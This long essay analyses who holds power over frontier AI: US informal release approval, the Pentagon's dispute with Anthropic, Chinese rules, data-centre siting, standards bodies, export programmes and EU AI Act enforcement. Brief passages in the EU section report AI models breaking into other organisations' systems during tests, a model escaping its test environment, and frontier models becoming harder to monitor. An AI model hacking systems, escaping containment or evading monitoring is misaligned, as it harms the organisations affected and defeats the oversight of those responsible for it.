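The Anthropic case changed what "voluntary" meant. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and it had told the government who was taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch and was limiting it at the government's request. While OpenAI was waiting, Lee (2026) reached the conclusion stated in the title *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. The administration approved a broad release in early July.

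The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the argument at greater length. No law required OpenAI to wait, but the company had just seen what happened to a competitor that displeased the administration. The centre is a left-leaning think tank critical of the president, and its analysis relies partly on inferring OpenAI's motives. Still, a company that launches only when officials agree behaves much as it would under a licence.

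The resulting system has few of the usual protections of licensing. The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August and declined to publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found in October that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who could see it, or whether it barred developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A company cannot easily challenge a standard it has not seen, and officials can treat one developer more harshly than another without having to explain why.

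The leading developers may also benefit. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* applies Farrell and Newman's idea of a chokepoint to the executive order. Developers design the framework jointly with the government and help choose who gets early access, which could last indefinitely. Smaller companies left out would then compete against rivals with better models and official approval. OpenAI said it wanted mandatory evaluations. That fits this interpretation, but a company worried about dangerous models would ask for the same thing. Whatever OpenAI's motive, the state and the largest companies can both gain power at the expense of everyone else.

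### Stopping a company and directing it

A government can stop a release with one order, but making a company supply what the government wants is harder. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began when the company sought limits on the military's use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon insisted on the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused.

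In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it usually applies to foreign adversaries. In August a federal court in California found one of two designations to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The designations rest on different laws, so both rulings can stand. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The appeals ruling was still in force in mid-November.

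That argument gives considerable support to the view that companies hold the power, because a supplier that can change or withdraw a model after delivery keeps some control over even the Pentagon. The government could punish Anthropic and buy elsewhere, and OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems a day after the government moved against Anthropic. But the government had not made Anthropic provide the service on the government's terms. If Anthropic had been the only company with a suitable model, the Pentagon would have had to choose between accepting the limits and going without.

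### How Beijing directs its companies

China has a formal approval system. Under its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023), a company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not a company's internal research, so Chinese officials also have more formal control over a model's release than over its development. One difference is that China publishes its rule, so developers can read it. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the United States could regulate AI at home without stifling competition, as they think China and European states do.

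Beijing's resistance to Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips showed that it is also willing to limit what Chinese companies can buy, even during a shortage. No American official has imposed a comparable sacrifice on the whole US industry.

Beijing can steer demand towards Huawei, but it cannot make Huawei's factories meet it. China's example shows how much further a state can go in directing companies if it is prepared to accept the drawbacks, but it isn't evidence that such direction produces better models.

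### Land, electricity and permits

American states and towns influence the pace of AI in a different way, because every data centre needs a site, a grid connection and usually local consent. By April 2026, eleven states were considering bans or conditional restrictions on new data centres, according to *Which States Will Win the AI Race?*, an essay that favours faster construction.

On 7 April voters in Festus, Missouri, removed half the city council for supporting a $6 billion data centre. Labour unions and the state's governor backed the project, and the developer had promised $5 million for a fire station, improvements to the water system and yearly payments to the community. The essay attributes the revolt mainly to anger at the council's handling of the deal. Its author wants fewer local vetoes, so this account may understate other objections, but it suggests that money alone will not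 always win local consent.

In Texas, counties have little power over land use. When residents of Brazoria County tried to block a data centre, the county could refuse the developer some tax incentives but could not stop the project. OpenAI and its partners chose Abilene, Texas, for the first site of Stargate, their $500 billion data centre venture. Mississippi does more to help developers, bringing local governments and investors together early to agree on incentives. xAI is building a $20 billion data centre and gas facility there, and Elon Musk has praised the state's speed.

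Competition for data centres mostly affects where companies build them. Virginia introduced a tax break for data centre equipment in poorer counties in 2008 and extended it to the whole state in 2010, after losing an Apple project to North Carolina. Data centres now provide half of Loudoun County's tax revenue. Much of that investment would presumably have gone to another state if Virginia had offered nothing. Similarly, a town that refuses a project can send it elsewhere with some delay, but only restrictions in many states at once, or a national shortage of electricity, would noticeably slow frontier AI development.

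This gives local governments less power to slow AI than Lutnick had, since they can delay future capacity but cannot switch off a model that is already running. They can do somewhat more to speed it up, because a quick permit lets a developer use chips months earlier. That helps only while sites and electricity limit construction, and state legislatures can do little about a shortage of South Korean memory chips.

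## Whether infrastructure decides technical standards

Howard Lutnick took Fable 5 off the market with one letter, but getting engineers around the world to build their products in the same way takes technical standards. On the infrastructure view, whoever controls the computing power should end up writing those standards. That is largely true of the standards closest to the chips. Further from the hardware, companies and countries with less computing power have often had more influence than those with the most.

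### CUDA and the cost of leaving Nvidia

Nvidia released CUDA, the software for programming its chips, in 2007, years before neural networks became the chips' main use. Most AI developers rarely write CUDA code. They use a framework such as PyTorch, which calls Nvidia's libraries to multiply matrices or pass data between chips. Those libraries run only on Nvidia hardware.

A program that uses only PyTorch's standard functions may need few changes to run on chips other than Nvidia's. Code that engineers have tuned by hand for Nvidia's processors is harder to move. They have to rewrite it, check that the model still gives the same results, and often work out why it runs more slowly at first.

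Whether switching chips is worth the trouble depends on how much computing a company buys. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival's chips would do the same work for 20% less. A cloud company that spends $1 billion a year on Nvidia chips would save $200 million annually, so if moving its code cost $40 million, the switch would pay for itself in about ten weeks. A start-up that spends $2 million a year would save only $400,000, so a move that cost $1 million would take two and a half years to pay off, and by then the new chips would be well on the way to being outdated.

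CUDA ties small developers to Nvidia more tightly than it ties large ones. Google and Amazon design their own chips, and Anthropic uses both companies' chips alongside Nvidia's. Stanford HAI estimates that Nvidia supplied a little over 60% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, which would leave nearly 40% on chips that CUDA does not support. Better coding models should make switching away from CUDA cheaper, since much of the cost is engineers' time.

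CUDA's success owes more to its early arrival than to ownership of machines. Engineers had built libraries and careers around it before rivals offered a good alternative. Nvidia also kept CUDA closed, so every program written for it added to demand for Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia sells most of its chips, and Google, which owns more AI compute than anyone else, has used its own chips since 2015 without displacing CUDA. Power over this standard therefore belongs to the company that supplies the chips, and the owner or host of a data centre gets little of it.

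### Cloud interfaces and agent protocols

Cloud companies, not always the largest, have also set standards. Amazon opened its storage service, S3, in 2006, and rivals later copied its commands so that customers could keep using their existing software. Amazon was both early and large, so this case cannot show whether its timing or its size mattered more.

Kubernetes is a better test, and in this case openness mattered more than the number of machines. The software starts, stops and moves programs across many machines. Google, whose cloud business was much smaller than Amazon's, developed it, published the code in 2014 and handed it to a neutral foundation a year later. Amazon had a competing system but eventually offered Kubernetes as well.

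The same thing has happened with AI agents. An agent needs to read files, search databases and operate other programs. If ten AI products each needed a separate connector for each of 500 tools, developers would write 5,000 connectors. With a shared protocol, each product and each tool needs only one connector, for a total of 510. Anthropic published such a protocol, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024.

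Anthropic owned very little hardware, so it could not have imposed MCP by controlling data centres. Instead, it gave the protocol away. In December 2025 the Linux Foundation (2025), a non-profit that manages open-source projects, announced a new Agentic AI Foundation to manage MCP and related projects from OpenAI and the payments company Block. In *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, McCaffrey (2026) reported that MCP was the standard way to connect agents to tools by July 2026. The foundation published that article, so it is not a neutral source, but OpenAI's participation suggests that MCP has spread well beyond Anthropic. However, an analyst told CIO Dive that early users struggled with security concerns and frequent updates.

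Large cloud companies still affect what such a protocol looks like. McCaffrey, one of MCP's core maintainers, works at Microsoft. In earlier versions, a server often had to store the session, so an agent's later requests had to reach the same machine or one that shared its memory. The July revision removed that requirement, so any machine in a fleet can now answer any request. The change helps everyone who runs MCP at large scale, and the companies with the biggest fleets probably gain the most. The foundation also promised at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature, which makes it safer for other companies to depend on the protocol.

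MCP may not become the only standard. China's main electronics standards institute and more than 70 companies launched a joint initiative on agent protocols in 2025, according to SESEC's *CEN-CENELEC JTC21 Involved in 2025 World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC)*. SESEC, which follows Chinese standards work for Europe's standards bodies, also lists nine guidance documents on agents that China is preparing, on topics such as how agents identify and find one another, in its *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). Chinese officials may later turn these documents into national standards, some of them mandatory. Foreign companies would then have to follow the mandatory ones to sell in China, regardless of who owned the computing infrastructure.

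### How formal bodies write a standard

The main international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, or SC 42 for short. It belongs jointly to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies. A text usually goes through these steps, several of which *La norme technique comme catalyseur de transfert de connaissances* (2026) describes for ISO's work on educational technology:

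1. A national body, another committee or a partner organisation proposes a standard. The committee's member countries vote on whether to start, and several must offer experts.
2. A working group of experts writes a draft under a convenor.
3. All ISO members receive the draft and have 12 weeks to vote and comment.
4. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.
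5. The group deals with the comments, and ISO publishes the standard and usually charges for copies.

If thirty participating countries vote, twenty have to approve the text, and eight can block it. The United States hosts most of the world's AI compute but has only one vote, the same as Iceland would have, so it needs allies to pass or block a standard.

The vote comes late, however, and by then the experts who write the draft have decided most of its content. National bodies nominate these experts, but employers generally pay for their time and travel. Large multinationals therefore supply most of them, as *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) notes, while small firms, universities and campaign groups struggle to keep up.

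Other bodies allocate votes differently. The IEEE, an engineers' association, gives votes to individuals or companies rather than countries, and requires 75% approval. Companies can join the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, and write proposals, but governments have the final say on texts that affect regulation.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC weight national votes by population, according to *Status and Future Prospects of the Standardization Framework Industry 4.0* (2025). Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, writes the technical standards for the EU's AI Act. A company that follows one of these "harmonised" standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law, so the committee has unusual influence. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) explains that anyone in a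 member country can comment on the committee's drafts during a public enquiry.

### Who takes part

Participation and leadership in these standards bodies differ greatly from the distribution of computing power. If they matched it, the United States would dominate all of the bodies and China would have a minor role.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute added since 2022, by location | 72% | about 10% |
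| Contributions to ITU standards work, 2025 | 5% | 47% |
| Editors of ITU texts, December 2025 | 3% | 68% |
| ITU rapporteurs, who lead work on a topic, December 2025 | 5% | 32% |
| Leadership of SC 42 | Chair and secretariat | Two of five working groups |
| Company representatives identified in JTC 21, January 2025 | nearly 25% | 7% |

The ITU figures come from a survey of standards work that Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2026) published in March. China made 1,891 of 4,033 contributions, South Korea 525, India 225 and the United States 186. These contributions cover all of the ITU's telecommunications standards, of which AI is only a part. An AI example from June 2026 is a proposal on how to identify network traffic from generative AI. ITU (2026) lists it under China Telecom, China Unicom and the research institute Zhejiang Lab.

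China's share of contributions was also 47% from 2022 to 2024, so the shortage of advanced chips has not visibly reduced its participation. The largest contributors were telecoms operators. China Telecom took part in 599 proposals, China Unicom in 474 and China Mobile in about 420, compared with 255 for Huawei. Many of these were joint proposals, which count once for each organisation involved.

A country can write many proposals that lead to little-used standards. The Japanese survey treats downloads as a rough sign of a standard's influence in the market, and suggests that texts with few downloads may matter only within the ITU. Texts on transmission networks and on multimedia are downloaded the most. The United States made 140 of its 186 contributions to the group on transmission networks, so American companies may be ignoring much of the ITU because they don't think its other work matters.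 But China contributed more than three times as many proposals as the United States to that group too.

Leadership is more evenly divided in SC 42. According to ISO, the American standards body ANSI runs the secretariat, and Wael Diab, an American, will chair the committee until the end of 2027. He has chaired it since it was created in 2017, well before today's race to build data centres. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) recorded that Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China each led one working group in November 2024. By December 2025 China had taken over the American-led group on data and still led the one on computational methods.

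More than 100 Chinese experts were registered with the committee by then. They had led six published standards and were working on five more, according to SESEC. This is part of a longer trend. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024) found that China had become the most active participant across ISO and IEC. Büthe and Mattli's theory, in which influence goes to those who arrive early with expertise and a common position, explains these results better than ownership of computing power does.

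### American companies in Europe's committee

JTC 21 seems at first to fit the infrastructure view better. It has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), but does not publish their names. In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 members from LinkedIn and other public sources. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 worked for consultancies (55% in total), while only 13 came from civil society.

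More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, and nearly a quarter for American ones. A multinational can pay to join the national standards body in every country where it has a branch, which lets it have employees in several delegations. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Companies can also offer their internal policies as the first draft of a standard, which makes the final version easier for them to follow.

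The sample is not random, since people who advertise their committee work online may differ from those who don't. But the number of committee members from each company does not match its computing power. IBM, which is not a hyperscaler, had four current employees on the committee, the same as Microsoft. Amazon had two, and Google, with a quarter of the world's AI compute, had at least one. These companies all have money, European offices and long experience of standards work. Data centres help to pay for this work, as do other profitable businesses.

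American influence can also reach Europe through SC 42, because JTC 21 has to consider adopting international texts, according to *fiche technique ai act standards*, a summary from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. But in October 2025 SC 42 decided not to develop two AI Act standards in parallel with the Europeans after CEN and CENELEC suspended their usual consensus process. The United States was among the countries opposed to the European move, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU AI standard setters' pause of consensus process has international fallout*. Companies may therefore face separate European and international standards on the same subject.

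An international standard may also do little to bind even the experts who write it. China leads SC 42's work on managing the risks of generative AI, and specialists from Alibaba Cloud contribute to it. In December 2025 the same specialists were drafting a Chinese national standard on the subject. According to SESEC, they planned to use the international framework but substantially rewrite the technical specifications. Many of their colleagues wanted to publish the Chinese version first.

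### Selling a whole American package

Governments have noticed that having computing infrastructure does not automatically let them set technical standards, and the United States is trying to export both together. The White House's *Executive Order 14320—Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) aims to ensure that "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide". The Commerce Department set up the American AI Exports Program to carry out the order.

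Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), groups of companies apply with a package of five layers: hardware and cloud services, data systems, models, security, and applications such as software for hospitals. The rules exclude open-weight models from Chinese developers and favour packages in which at least 51% of the hardware's value is American. American diplomats then promote approved packages abroad, and the companies may get faster export licences and help with financing.

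The department received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November 2026 it named the first 33 groups. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, with "SI" standing for "Super Intelligence", Stan reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). Nineteen companies lead the 33 groups, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026).

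The rules on standards are much weaker than the executive order's language. A package has to follow American cybersecurity standards "or comparable frameworks appropriate to the target market", so an exporter may be able to use the buyer's standards instead. In exceptional cases, a foreign company can supply the main hardware or the model for its own country. These concessions make the packages easier to sell but less likely to spread American specifications.

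The programme offers no evidence yet that buyers adopt American standards along with American chips. By early December, the first groups had been on the list for less than three weeks, and selection does not mean that a group has made a sale. Even a sale would not settle the matter, because the government might be approving deals that companies would have pursued anyway, as Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*.

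The shutdown of Fable 5 made these packages harder to sell abroad, according to people in the industry quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*. A buyer who fears losing access has good reason to insist on standards that work with several suppliers.

In a separate agreement with Qatar, the United States obtained security commitments in return for chips. On 23 November the Department of Commerce agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips by the end of 2028, two-thirds of them for data centres in Qatar that American companies will operate. Qatar's commitments include rules on physical security, remote access and checks on customers' identity, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). The announcement names no technical standard. Control over chips allowed the United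 States to set conditions on who may use them, which matters a great deal for security but does not determine how Qatar's engineers build or test AI.

### Chinese equipment and open-weight models

China turns exports into standards differently. According to Rhodium Group, it innovates at home, demonstrates success and then uses that success to shape global standards in favour of Chinese firms. China is strong in wireless networks and connected devices, and Rhodium Group thinks it could become the default supplier for newly industrialising countries that want AI in their factories.

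The approach makes most sense for network equipment, which has to work with the equipment around it. Huawei, for example, took part in 193 proposals to the ITU's group on transmission networks, which covers products Huawei sells. But an international standard also lets a competitor such as Nokia build compatible equipment, so it can help Chinese exports without tying the buyer to China. Chinese participants see standards as a route to foreign markets, according to SESEC's report on a meeting where Huawei and Alibaba described their work in international bodies. In that case, standards help sell the infrastructure, the opposite of what the infrastructure view predicts.

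Rhodium Group's account describes a plausible strategy but does not show that it has worked for AI. Better evidence would be foreign governments requiring Chinese test methods when they buy AI, or foreign factories choosing a Chinese agent protocol because their equipment came from China.

Adopting an open-weight model commits users to even fewer technical standards. A company in Brazil can run a Chinese model on Nvidia chips with American software. DeepSeek also designed its online service to accept requests in OpenAI's format, so customers could switch without rewriting their programs. Amazon's rivals adopted its S3 interface for the same reason. A Chinese model may therefore become popular without changing the surrounding standards.

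### Where hardware makes the difference

The owner of a technology can keep control of a standard if nobody can use the standard without buying the owner's product. CUDA works this way, so Nvidia's position in chips gives it lasting power over how developers program them. MCP and SC 42's texts don't give anyone this kind of control, because anyone with the specification can build a compatible product. Their success depends on timing, openness and people willing to attend the meetings. A law can still make such a standard compulsory in one market, as JTC 21's influence shows.

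Even control over hardware standards weakens when the supplier refuses to sell. Chinese engineers are drafting CLink, a family of specifications for connecting accelerators at high speed, including inside very large clusters. Their stated aim is an "autonomous and controllable" system of standards for computing infrastructure, according to SESEC's *Summary of China's SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026* (2026). Another Chinese group is trying to make different domestic chips work together, which would let customers avoid depending on Huawei alone.

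CLink could become important abroad if China starts exporting large numbers of AI chips, but Huawei's output is far below Nvidia's, so exports on that scale are still some way off.

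## Whether a regulator with little computing power can bind those who have it

A legal rule has to bind even companies that would rather ignore it, whereas engineers may adopt a technical standard because it is useful. The EU is the best test of whether a regulator without much computing power can bind such companies. Europe has about 5% of the world's AI compute, and most developers affected by its AI Act train their models in the United States.

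### What the AI Act requires of model developers

The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, list four main duties for a developer that releases such a model:

- Write technical documentation.
- Give companies that build on the model the information they need to use it.
- Adopt a copyright policy, which includes respecting website owners' refusals to let others mine their data.
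- Publish a summary of the training data, using a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

Developers of free, open-source models have only the last two duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must also test them, partly by attacking them to find weaknesses, and reduce the risks, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyberattacks, biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control among those risks.

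The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. If an H100 sustains 400 trillion operations a second, 10,000 of them would reach the threshold in about a month:

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 10,000) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days.

Grok 4 used about fifty times as much. EngGPT2's pre-training used less than a hundredth of it.

A developer must notify the AI Office within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that a model will pass it. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that training on this scale takes a lot of planning and that developers reserve the computing power in advance. They therefore know early that a model will qualify, which gives the EU advance warning of training runs on machines it neither owns nor hosts.

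The threshold will become a poorer guide to capability as better methods let developers do more with fewer operations. The European Commission's text of *Article 51* requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology, and allows it to designate a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

### The powers that began in August 2026

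For the first year, the Commission could not punish a developer that ignored these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has had a range of powers, from mild to severe:

1. The AI Office holds technical discussions with the developer. The European Commission calls these its "first tool of choice" and was already using them before August.
2. It sends a formal request for information, with a deadline.
3. It evaluates the model itself, and the developer has to provide access.
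4. The Commission asks the developer to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, it can also make a developer's own promises binding.
5. It imposes a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer can be fined for ignoring a request, giving misleading answers or refusing access, as well as for breaking the main rules. The European Commission's text of *Article 101* gives the developer a right to be heard before being fined, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

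None of this requires the EU to own large data centres. To evaluate a model, its experts can send test questions to it while it runs on the developer's own machines.

The maximum fine is large but affordable for a leading developer. If Anthropic takes in as much in the second half of 2026 as in the first, its turnover for the year will be about $33 billion, and the maximum fine, at 3% of turnover, will be about $1 billion. The company spent almost nine times that on compute in six months. Losing the European market would be a bigger threat to most developers. But a ban would also take the model away from European businesses that use it, so the Commission may hesitate to impose one.

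### Requests for information, but no penalties

The AI Office first used its new powers within a month, to request information from AI companies. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them.

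One set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor models after release. The other concerned copyright and training data and, according to Mondaq, went to companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal discussions. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, but a developer that ignores one can still face a fine.

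The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed that they included OpenAI and Anthropic (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). Models from both companies had broken into other organisations' systems during tests that summer.

In November the Commission sent the two companies more questions, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

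Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) explains that requests like the EU's in October come before any formal investigation, although Punto Informatico describes the October requests as an investigation. The requests are not penalties, and by early December the Commission had not announced a fine or a restriction on any general-purpose model under the Act.

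The models in these incidents were still in testing, and some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the EU would not apply the rules to testing itself, but that they would apply if a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. A court may have to decide whether that interpretation is right.

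Even on the Commission's reading, the EU has little authority over a model that a company keeps to itself and manages to contain. A country that hosts the training run could make a safety test a condition of using the data centre, as Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggested. The EU can rarely do this because few such runs take place on its territory.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from 2025, sets out one way to comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral signed it (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Both companies must still obey the Act, but have to show by other means that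 they do.

The signatories include most of the leading American developers, which suggests that they take the EU market seriously. It is weaker evidence that signing changes what they do. *MÖVE* (2026), a study of language models for the German public sector, scored the documentation of 39 models. Models from signatories averaged 27.6 and the others 26.3. Signatories explained the use of their models better but disclosed less about training data and computing power. This may be partly because more of the other developers publish their weights, which requires them to document more.

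*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found a larger gap of 11.2 points in the signatories' favour. Most of it came from what companies disclose about their models after release. The index compares different companies, so the gap could exist because more open companies were more willing to sign. It concluded that the Act had little effect on transparency so far, because the EU could not yet impose penalties and the Code came out midway through the research.

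### Why citing the Act proves little

A study by the Thomson Reuters Foundation seems to show that the Act has a wide reach. The foundation collected data on 2,973 companies and found that 47% of those citing the Act in their governance disclosures had their headquarters outside the EU. Hajdari, in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, gives the other percentages needed to turn this into a number of companies:

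- 13% of the 2,973 had a formal framework for governing AI, which is about 386 companies.
- 53% of those cited the Act, or about 205.
- 47% of those had headquarters outside the EU, or about 96.

The 47% therefore represents about 3% of the companies in the study. American firms make up 35% of this group, or about 34 companies. Many are technology firms, and one in five American IT companies in the data cited the Act.

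Hajdari says the companies outside the EU have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but many of the 96 may cite it because they sell in the EU and so must obey it. That would show that the EU can regulate its own market. Its rules would have spread further if companies also applied them to customers elsewhere.

Companies can also cite a law without changing anything they do. Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* notes that the foundation drew its data from public disclosures and survey answers. The data therefore mostly records what companies say about themselves. In the same data, 72% of companies did not assess their AI's impact, according to Thomson Reuters. Only 12.4% had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions.

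Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found something similar among developers. They searched Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, for explicit mentions of the Act in documentation, discussions and descriptions of changes to files. Only about 1,500 of more than 78 million records mentioned it. In documentation, developers who mentioned the Act mostly stated that their model complied or that its users were responsible for complying, but rarely explained how. Others stated that the Act did not apply because theirs was not a general-purpose model.

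The search covered material up to early September 2026, only a month after enforcement began. A developer can also comply without mentioning the law, so the study may have missed real changes. But the study found no sign that most developers routinely take the Act into account.

Privacy law had a much clearer effect. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI companies around the world use the GDPR's terms in their privacy policies, while only Mistral explicitly referred to the AI Act. The comparison is slightly unfair because the Act was newer and is not mainly about privacy.

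### What developers have changed

The best evidence of a change in conduct comes from the summaries of training data that the Act requires developers to publish. By March 2026, seven months after that duty took effect, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) had found only five summaries to assess. Four, including those from small open-source teams, met the Act's requirements, but Microsoft's summary for its Phi model did not. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none.

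Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* reports that after the Commission gained the power to impose fines, OpenAI said it was publishing the summaries to comply with the Act. The timing suggests that the prospect of a fine mattered more than the duty to publish. Still, the AI Office had to write to many other companies that had published none.

The EU's AI Act requires AI-generated content to carry machine-readable marks, and Anthropic announced that future Claude models would comply by watermarking the text they generate. Readers will not notice the watermark, but software will be able to detect it. If Anthropic watermarks text for users everywhere, the rule will have changed a product outside the EU, even though the company could presumably have limited the feature to Europe.

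A consultant told Axios that notices telling people they are talking to a chatbot had already spread beyond Europe. Brookings had predicted this, but one consultant's impression is not conclusive evidence.

Changes in safety practice are harder to attribute to the EU. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both the EU Code and a Californian law, so the Code was only part of the reason for it. OpenAI had also used an internal framework for serious risks since 2023. The new document gives the public and regulators more information about how the company handles risk, but it does not show that the company tests its models differently. Google added harmful manipulation, which matches a category in the Code, to the risks it tracks.

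The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic also told the Commission about that summer's hacking incidents before making them public. They did so at the end of July, just before the Commission could impose fines. The disclosures gave the EU information about events on computers it did not control.

Nearly all of these changes concern what companies disclose. There is much less evidence that the EU has affected how developers train frontier models or when they release them.

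### Delays and a shortage of staff

The EU has postponed some of the AI Act's main provisions. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). The Commission proposed the law on 19 November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

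In July 2025 more than 45 European companies, including Airbus, Mistral and ASML, asked for a two-year delay. The Commission refused, according to The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025). When it changed its mind four months later, its proposal tied the new dates to when technical standards and the arrangements for checking compliance would be ready, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The European committee JTC 21, which was responsible for the standards, had not finished them.

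A shortage of compute is a poor explanation for JTC 21's delay, because more data centres would not have helped it finish sooner. The Omnibus was also only partly a retreat. It kept the enforcement powers over general-purpose models and added a ban, from 2 December 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*.

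The AI Office is also short of people. In July 2026 it had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, but hiring them depends on the EU's 2027 budget. A report by the campaign group Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommends having at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. Europe could fix the shortage by spending more on salaries, though it would have to compete for experts with the companies it regulates.

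A shortage of compute better explains why the EU struggles to check what developers report about their own compute use and safety test results. In an open letter in November, campaigners, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims. If a model was trained in Europe, inspectors could compare the developer's figures with the data centre's electricity use and billing records, but if it was trained in Texas, they would need cooperation from the company or the US government.

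### Trade threats and missing products

President Trump has repeatedly threatened to retaliate over EU rules for technology companies. In July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price".

A year earlier, in August 2025, Trump threatened on Truth Social that countries with digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory would face higher tariffs and restrictions on exports of American technology and chips. The same month, the EU said in a trade statement that it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. A region that could supply its own chips would have less reason to worry about such a threat.

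The threats have not stopped the Commission so far. It gained its powers over AI models days after Trump reacted to the Google fine, and used them to request information before the end of August. But such requests provoke much less anger than fines do. The Commission has not yet imposed a fine under these powers, but that does not show it is afraid of Washington, since four months is a short time for a case of this kind. A better test will come if it finds a serious breach by an American developer and has to choose a penalty.

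Some companies have kept products out of Europe. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) recounts that Meta declined to release an advanced model there in 2024, citing regulatory uncertainty. A shortage of European data centres did not cause that decision, since Meta could have served European users from machines elsewhere. Those users could also have used other models. In terms of the earlier worked example, Meta judged that one product was not worth the cost of complying, but it did not leave the EU market.

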